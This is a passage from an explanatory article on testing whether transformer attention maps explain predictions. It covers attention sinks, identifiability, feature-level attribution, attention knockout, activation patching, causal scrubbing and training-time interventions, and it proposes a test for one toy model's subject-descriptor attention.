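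Ran-Milo also trained models on 16-token sequences. In a model with two layers of two heads each, the same arrangement Lubana and colleagues used, every head had a strong sink. In a larger model with four layers of four heads each, some heads had none. Similar behaviour occurs in large language models. Ran-Milo cites a 2025 study by Barbero and colleagues of a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

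The proof covers attention layers without MLPs and requires outputs very close to zero, so it doesn't show that the model of Lubana and colleagues must have sinks. In a language model, a head can produce some irrelevant output without harm if later components don't use it. Sinks are still a plausible alternative explanation for part of the pattern in the published maps. If a template has no adjective before the subject, the subject is the first word of the sentence, where sinks often form, so the rise in attention to the subject after 30,000 iterations could be partly the growth of a sink.

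Two things count against this explanation. Accuracy on descriptors improved over the same period, and a pure sink could not have contributed to that. The strings may also begin with extra tokens that specify the task, and those would be more natural sinks than the subject. But one head could use the subject as a sink while another copies it, so the maps alone can't rule the explanation out. A template that begins with an adjective would help test it, because the subject would no longer come first. Measuring the value vectors would also help, because a sink should have a short value vector.

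### When different weights give the same output

A further problem is that different attention weights can produce the same output. If a head's value vectors are single numbers, and the values at three words are 1, 2 and 3, then the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2, and so do the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first set puts most of the attention on the first and third words, while the second puts most of it on the second word, but everything after the head is the same.

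Brunner and colleagues showed that if a row has n weights and the value vectors have d entries, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change the weights without changing the head's output. When this number is positive, the weights are not identifiable, meaning that one can't work them out from the output. In the example, it is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

They proposed subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect and called the rest effective attention. In BERT, where d is 64, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and became less similar to it as texts got longer. The large weights on the separator token in BERT's middle layers mostly disappeared, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths.

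Effective attention can be negative, so its weights are no longer shares that sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights as proper shares. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that Brunner and colleagues left out how the model computes its weights. Any alternative weights would also have to come from queries and keys, so identifiability also depends heavily on the size of the keys.

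This problem mostly doesn't affect the maps of Lubana and colleagues. Their heads are probably 64 dimensions wide, and their templates have about seven tokens. Seven value vectors in 64 dimensions will normally be linearly independent, so only one set of weights gives a particular output. The longest sentence in a sample of 1,000 from their language had 107 tokens, and even there the problem would affect only rows after the 65th.

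A head that uses only a few of its 64 dimensions is an exception. If a head copies only whether a noun is a person, its value vectors are effectively single numbers, and many different attention weights would give nearly the same output.

Even when a head's output determines its weights, different weights can lead to the same prediction, as they did in the toy model when the weight on "man" moved to "was". Identifiable weights can also differ between training runs, since each run learns its own value vectors.

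### Why the head attended there

Even after these corrections, a map doesn't show why a weight is large. "adv9" may attend to "subj102" because that word is one place back, because it is a subject, or because it is this particular subject. Each reason predicts a different map for other sentences.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a method that researchers at Anthropic developed for this question. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few features. A feature is a direction in the vector space that researchers can often label, such as "first name". Because an attention score is a dot product of a query and a key, it then splits into a sum with one term for each pair of features:

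score = Σ_a Σ_b (contribution of query feature a with key feature b)

The largest terms show what the head was responding to. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete "Aunt" with "Sally" after a passage about a visit to "Aunt Sally". An earlier version of the method could show only that the model attended to "Sally", which Kamath and colleagues do not consider a useful explanation. The new version showed that the relevant heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle feature from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted other typical aunts' names instead.

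The method explains the attention scores but only partly explains the weights, because the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores at the other positions too. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the terms at those other positions, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turn such feature pairs into rules. Under one such rule, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" might make "English" more likely. An absence rule covers a particular case with the opposite effect, such as "Montreal" followed by "speaks" making "English" less likely. Counting rules arise when these two kinds of rule compete and the more frequent pattern determines the outcome. In GPT-2 small, about 100 rules of the first kind described a majority of the features well,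 although later layers were harder to describe.

Absence rules can mislead anyone reading an attention map. "Montreal" may get more attention than any other city in the text when it makes "English" less likely. Friedman and colleagues found such rules for more than a quarter of features even in the first layer.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) divides the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts. A query and a key get a high attention score when they match within one of these parts. The paper checks the method in a simplified setting before using it on large language models.

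These methods can uncover reasons for an attention weight that are hard to guess from the words. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

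This head seems to connect places that do not belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, one of them wrongly. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. Assuming that attention links words that fit together would therefore lead to reading the head backwards. The researchers say they only partly understand the head, because many of its other examples do not follow this pattern.

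Another head they studied had three unrelated functions, including connecting the two halves of a year such as 1776. A head's behaviour on a narrow set of sentences can therefore be a poor guide to its general behaviour. Lubana and colleagues recorded attention maps for ordinary descriptive and relative sentences, but the same four heads also had to unscramble sentences and build sentences around given words.

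In a model that small, researchers can investigate the reasons for a weight without training an autoencoder. Each vector that enters the first block is the sum of a token vector and a position vector, so every first-block score splits into four terms if the rescaling by layer normalisation is treated as fixed for a given sentence. Suppose the score from "adv9" to "subj102" is 6, and the pair of positions contributes 5 and the pair of tokens 1. The head then mostly attends one place back, and would do the same if the word there were a preposition. If the tokens contributed 5 and the positions 1, the head would probably still attend to the subject if it were elsewhere in the sentence.

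By the second block, each vector is a sum of five parts, because two heads and an MLP have added their outputs to the original two, so a score has 25 terms. In the last block of GPT-2 small, a score would have 21,025. Because positions compete for attention, explaining a weight also requires comparing the 25 terms for one word with those for every other word in the row, which is feasible when a template has seven words.

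## Testing a map by intervention

If "slowly" attends strongly to "man" in "tall man slowly", a reader may conclude that the model uses "man" to choose the verb. We can test this conclusion by removing the information from "man". If the conclusion is right, the model should then choose worse verbs. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the narrowest definition of "mechanistic" interpretability requires causal evidence of this kind. They add that researchers now back their interpretations of attention patterns with causal tests more often than they used to.

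### Replacing a word

The easiest experiment changes the input and keeps the model fixed. An experimenter records the probability of every descriptor after "man was", then replaces "man" with "telephone" and records the probabilities again. Only attention can bring information about the subject to the position of "was", so if the probabilities change, at least one head must have carried some. The experiment doesn't show which head, because the result would be the same if the head with the darkest square contributed nothing and another head carried all the information.

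In a synthetic language, the replacement can be another word with the same role, so the new sentence is as normal as the old one. The choice of replacement determines what the experiment can detect. If a model uses only the subject's class, its prediction will change when "man" is replaced with "telephone", but not when it is replaced with "lawyer", which is in the same class as "man".

### Blocking one edge

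A more specific test cuts the connection (or edge) between one attending position and one attended position without changing the words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls this attention knockout. The method sets the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions.

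They used it to study how two language models complete factual statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". The models were a 48-block version of GPT-2 and the 28-block GPT-J, each tested on about 1,200 statements that it completed correctly. They blocked edges from the last position in every head of several neighbouring blocks at once (nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J) to make it harder for the information to get through in the next block instead.

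Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So the method can show which words matter and in which layers the model retrieves information from them. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) applied it to facts in several languages and found that the last position gets information about the subject mainly in layers 10 to 20.

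The method used to block an edge can affect the result. In the toy model, setting the score of "man" to minus infinity rescales the other two weights and leaves "tall" with a probability of 0.53. Setting the weight of "man" to zero after the softmax leaves the other weights unchanged and gives "tall" a probability of 0.45. "Tall" remains the top prediction only with the first method. A study should therefore report which method it used, and preferably try both.

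If blocking an edge has no effect, the model may not need the information, or it may get it by another route. In Lubana and colleagues' model, blocking the edge from "eAdj1" to "verb64" in both blocks still lets information pass between them through the preposition "in".

### Replacing or freezing a whole map

Blocking a connection tests whether it matters, but not whether the head needs its particular pattern of attention. To test that, one can replace the whole map. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how language models recover from corrupted inputs, gives a simple method. While the model runs, each position in the chosen heads divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier positions. The heads still copy information, because the value vectors still depend on the words, but they no longer give some positions more weight than others.

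Setting all three attention weights to one third in the toy model lowers the probability of "tall" only from 0.75 to 0.72. The prediction depends on information from "man", as blocking the edge showed, but hardly on the concentration of attention there that makes the map look meaningful. Hassid and colleagues used a milder version of this test, replacing a head's map with its own average.

Freezing a map helps explain the effect of replacing a word. When "telephone" replaces "man", the heads may give it a different amount of attention, and they also copy a different value vector. To separate these effects, one can record the maps for "man was" and force the model to use them on "telephone was". If the descriptors change as much as they did without freezing, differences in attention contributed little, and the value vectors produced the change.

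### Activations from another sentence

Activation patching, as discussed in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), overwrites some of a model's internal values with values saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, describes three runs. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the second, but with the vector at one layer and position taken from the first run. If the model's prediction shifts towards "Paris", that vector was enough to cause the change.

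One could run the model on "telephone was", save one head's output at "was", and insert it into a run on "man was". If "ringing" becomes more likely, the head's output contains information about the subject that later components use. Patching like this tests whether a component is sufficient, while blocking an edge tests whether a connection is necessary. The two results can differ if, for example, two heads both copy the subject, since each is then sufficient but not necessary.

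*PatchLens* interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information is elsewhere. But the information could also be in both places. If another head still copies "man", its output may outweigh the patched head's.

### Causal scrubbing

The experiments so far test one connection or component at a time. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests an explanation of a whole network. The explanation must specify which components matter and what information each one uses. The method then replaces every component's input with an input from a different example, chosen at random from those that match the original on the information that supposedly matters. If the explanation is right, making all these replacements together should leave the model's performance unchanged.

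Its developers tried it on a transformer with three blocks of two heads that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The model has no causal mask, so positions can also attend to later ones, and it was right 99.99% of the time. The developers believed one head in the second block and one in the third compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the other head in the third block checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The score is 100% if performance is unchanged and 0% if it is no better than with randomly shuffled answers.

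| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the numbers of brackets, and a third checks the nesting | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 93% |
| As above, and where those two heads get their information | 88% |
| As in the second row, and how the third head checks each position | 84% |
| All of these claims together | 72% |

The score falls because a more detailed explanation allows more replacements and has more ways to fail. An incorrect description can score well if it usually agrees with the correct one. The 88% in the first row might have seemed good enough if nobody had thought of the better explanation in the second row.

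The developers first assumed that a head in the first block spread its attention evenly over the current bracket and all later ones. Its actual attention map was close to that, but the head also gave some attention to earlier brackets. When the developers accounted for this, the score for the nesting check rose from 77% to 84%.

The scores are hard to interpret. A score of 72% corresponds to a loss of about 1.2, but a model that gave every string the overall 26% chance of being balanced would have a loss of only 0.57. The developers replied that the scrubbed model still makes very confident predictions, so its errors raise the loss a lot, and that the explanation is still quite meaningful. One of them later wrote that he did not really know what the numbers meant.

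They also tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-block model without MLPs. The simple version, which a reader would get from the two attention maps, has a single route between the two heads and recovered only 35% of performance. Adding further routes raised this to 86%.

### Unusual internal states

An intervention can put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. If a head always gives the subject a weight of about 0.9, setting that weight to zero gives later components an input they never normally receive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common methods push internal vectors outside their natural range. This can be harmless, or it can change the behaviour the experiment was meant to explain.

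In the bracket models of Wen and colleagues, for example, one possible map for "({}" puts 90% of the weight on the matched pair "{" and "}", which has no effect on the prediction because the two value vectors cancel. Blocking only "{" leaves the "}" vector uncancelled, so the head's rescaled output changes from (1, 0) to about (0.18, −0.98), and the model would probably predict the wrong bracket. This result would seem to confirm that the model relies on "{". Blocking both brackets leaves the rescaled output at (1, 0), as it should for a pair that doesn't affect the prediction.

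*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews similar problems with patching. One study found that patching only part of a vector can succeed by activating a route the model doesn't normally use, although other researchers dispute how often this happens. Causal scrubbing reduces the risk of unusual states by taking all its replacements from real inputs, but a combination of values from several inputs may still be new to the model.

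### Heads that compensate

Other parts of a model may take over when an experimenter disables a head. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have explained the compensation. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied GPT-2 small after removing three heads that copy the right name into the answer. Two later heads that normally work against copied names accounted for 39% of the recovery. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that models partly compensate for the loss of many heads in later layers.

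Compensation makes a head look less important than it is. This should be a smaller problem in a model with two blocks, because heads in the same block run in parallel and can't compensate for each other. If an experimenter disables a second-block head, only the last MLP and the final rescaling can compensate.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examine what one can learn by changing components one at a time. Call the components A and B, and write y for the model's output, for example the logit of the right word minus that of a wrong one. If A′ and B′ are their altered versions, one needs to compare

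[y(A, B′) − y(A, B)] with [y(A′, B′) − y(A′, B)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing B while A is normal, and the second is the effect of changing B after A has changed. Suppose y is 1 if at least one of the heads A and B copies the subject, and 0 otherwise. Disabling B has no effect while A works, but it lowers y by 1 once A is disabled. Ordinary patching measures only the first effect.

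In an idealised case where the output can be any cubic function of the components, changing one component at a time leaves 30% of the function's dimensions undetermined for two components, 63% for four and 71.4% for five. Real interactions can be much weaker. When Kadu and colleagues made the full comparison for a well-known pair of heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its usual size in the median run. They consider this result exploratory.

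One clear advantage of a small model is that an experimenter can test every combination of disabled heads. A model with four heads has only 15 such combinations.

### When a map changes as a skill appears

Lubana and colleagues also relied on timing, since their maps changed at about the same stages of training as the model's abilities. Other studies have found similar timing. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on web text and followed five grammatical rules. For each rule, they measured attention from the word whose form the rule governs to the earlier word that determines that form. This attention increased in a few heads, which differed from rule to rule, around the time the models began to apply the rule to unfamiliar phrases.

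They did not intervene on the attention, so the increase could be a cause of the new ability, an effect of it or a by-product of something else. Attention from "references" to "Paula" in "Paula references Robert" also can't help the model choose "references" over "reference", because that row of the map is used to predict the word after "references".

*The Emergence of Sparse Attention* explains why attention and ability might change together even if attention isn't the only cause. In its simplified model, the correct output is a fixed function of one vector in a sequence of T vectors. The model has to learn both which vector matters and what function to apply to it. At first its attention is uniform, so the relevant vector has a weight of only 1/T. Until the model starts to learn the function, more attention to that vector would not improve the output, so the attention score gets no training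 signal.

The weights that process the retrieved vector therefore start to improve first, roughly in proportion to training time t, and the attention score follows in proportion to t². Each speeds up the other's learning, and the loss drops suddenly after a long plateau, whose length is roughly proportional to T√d. Ordinary transformers with two layers and four heads behaved similarly, but with different exponents. Doubling the sequence length made the plateau about 1.7 times as long, and including the relevant token twice shortened it by the same factor.

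If this account is right, a map that sharpens just as an ability appears shows only part of what the model has learned. Yüksel and colleagues also concluded that their transformers learned each attention pattern at the same time as the weights that use it.

### Changing attention during training

Researchers can test whether an ability depends on an attention pattern by preventing the pattern from forming. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words. In normal training, some heads suddenly began to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss dropped steeply at about the same time, between 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and the model's grammatical judgements improved soon afterwards.

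They had reason not to trust this sequence alone, since across training runs, models with more grammatical attention were not better at predicting words. Disabling the attention in a finished model wouldn't settle the question either. A pattern that was useful early in training could remain after it stops being useful, and be so interconnected with other components that removing it still damages the model.

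Instead, they added a term to the training loss:

L = (ordinary loss) + λ × Σ (largest attention weight between two grammatically related words)

The sum runs over all such pairs in the text. A positive λ penalises attention between related words, and a negative λ rewards it. They trained three models for each setting. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, the model chooses between a correct and an incorrect sentence, so guessing would score 0.50.

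| Grammatical attention | Loss | Language understanding | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The penalty lowered the grammar score and removed its sudden rise, which is much stronger evidence than timing. Chen and colleagues conclude that grammatical attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. But the penalised models kept about 70% of the normal models' advantage over guessing, so they must have learned a lot of grammar in other ways. The penalty also discourages any head from attending to related words. The result shows that access to those words matters, but it is weaker evidence that a particular map explains a particular prediction.

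Rewarding attention for matching the grammar produced maps that matched it better than those of normal models, but the grammar score did not improve and the loss was much worse. A model can therefore perform worse even though its attention maps match the grammar more closely.

### Moving later maps into an earlier model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used ten training runs at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For a given prompt, such as a string of digits to repeat, they looked for the first saved checkpoint at which the model's top prediction was correct. The change was usually abrupt. In the case described in their post *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, the probability of the correct token jumped to about 0.6 within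 a short interval.

They then ran the prompt through this checkpoint, recorded one head's map, and installed it in the same head of the previous checkpoint, which was usually 1,000 steps older. The older model kept its own value vectors V, so replacing its map S with the newer map S′ changed the head's output from SV to S′V. After testing every head separately, they installed at the same time the maps of the 16 heads with the largest effects. They left out heads that were turning into attention sinks.

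The 16 maps recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The older checkpoint's value vectors and MLPs must therefore have been nearly good enough already, but it lacked the right attention. This agrees with *The Emergence of Sparse Attention*, where attention is the slower part to learn. No single head was responsible for the recovery. Repeating a string, for example, needed both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that copies.

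Choosing heads by their effect on a prompt and then testing them on the same prompt makes a large effect more likely. Baherwani and colleagues checked whether different prompts led to the same list of heads in the largest models. On average, 23% of the heads in either of two lists were in both, compared with 5% expected by chance, but the overlap ranged from 7% to 46% across runs.

Another difficulty is that an attention map can contain the answer. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". The selected head in the older checkpoint gave considerable weight to "John", while in the newer one it put most of the weight on "Mary". Earlier components of the newer model had presumably computed which name to attend to, and installing the newer map in the older model supplies that result. The experiment shows that attending to "Mary" is enough to produce the right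 answer, but not how the model learned to attend to that name.

They also trained small models on tasks with a known correct pattern. In one, each of 16 output bits depends on three of 16 input bits, and a one-block model with eight heads has to learn which three. Its loss fell in sudden drops, one each time the model learned the pattern for an output bit. When the researchers added a bonus to the correct attention scores, the model learned the task almost at once. In a harder version with eight relevant bits, a model without the bonus had made almost no progress after 10,000 training steps, while a model with it learned the task in under 1,000. In these tasks, the obstacle was finding the right positions. But those positions were fixed, and the researchers caution that patterns that depend on content may behave differently.

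### A test for "man was tall"

Together, these methods can test whether attention to the subject explains how Lubana and colleagues' model chooses descriptors. The team has published its code, so others could retrain the model and run the test.

The test uses sentences with a subject, a linking verb and a descriptor, such as "man was tall". The relevant row of the attention map is the one for "was", where the model predicts the descriptor. The score for each sentence is the total probability of the subject's 270 valid descriptors divided by the total probability of all descriptors. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) similarly measures the effect of an intervention by adding up the probabilities of a set of suitable continuations. If all 18,000 properties can be descriptors, a model that ignores the subject will score 1.5% on average, one that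 uses only the subject's class will score 15%, and a perfect one will score 100%.

The first test replaces "man" with "telephone" but still counts the descriptors that are valid for "man". If the model uses the subject, this score should fall almost to zero, and the score for descriptors of telephones should rise. The second test replaces "man" with "lawyer" to show whether the model uses more than the subject's class. If it uses only the class, the score for "man" will stay at 15%.

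The next step is to block the edge from "was" to the subject in the head whose map gives the subject a large weight. Blocking this edge in all four heads at once is useful only for checking that the code works. In such a short sentence, no other position can pass on information about the subject, so the model would lose all of it and the score would fall to about 1.5% whatever the maps looked like.

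The experimenter should then block a control edge with about the same weight in the same head. The row for "was" has few candidates. A starting token, if there is one, is a poor control because it may be an attention sink, and removing a sink changes little in any case. A better option is to put an adjective before the subject, as in "old man was tall", and block the edge to "old", which has no bearing on the descriptor. If the two edges have unequal weights, the experimenter should remove the same amount from both. The weight should be removed after the softmax, because blocking "old" before it would increase the weight on "man".

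The table shows three possible results with made-up scores.

| Condition | Supports the map | Another head does the work | General disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Subject from another class | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subject edge blocked in this head | 5% | 39% | 5% |
| Control edge blocked in this head | 38% | 39% | 6% |

The map is supported if the score falls a lot when the subject edge is blocked and very little when the control edge is blocked. One could require that blocking the subject edge remove at least half of the difference between the original score and 1.5%, and that blocking the control edge remove less than a tenth. These thresholds are arbitrary, but setting them before the test prevents a reader from treating every result as confirmation. The total probability of all descriptors should also stay high. If it falls, the block has disrupted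 the model's handling of grammar as well as of the subject.

If blocking either edge leaves the prediction unchanged, the reading of this head is wrong, unless another head copies the same information. Blocking the subject edge in every combination of heads would distinguish these cases. If a head with a weight of 0.1 on the subject affects the prediction more than one with a weight of 0.9, attention weight is a poor guide to influence. If blocking each edge has the same nonzero effect, the test has failed to isolate the subject. If replacing the subject has no effect on the prediction, no map can explain how the model uses it.

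The same score can test the inference from timing. Lubana and colleagues report that attention to the subject rises after 30,000 iterations. One can install the maps from iteration 50,000 in the model from iteration 30,000 of the same training run. If the score rises most of the way to its later level, the change in attention can account for most of the improvement. If it hardly rises, the model must also have needed better value vectors or MLPs. Installing the earlier maps in the later model shows whether the extra attention was needed.
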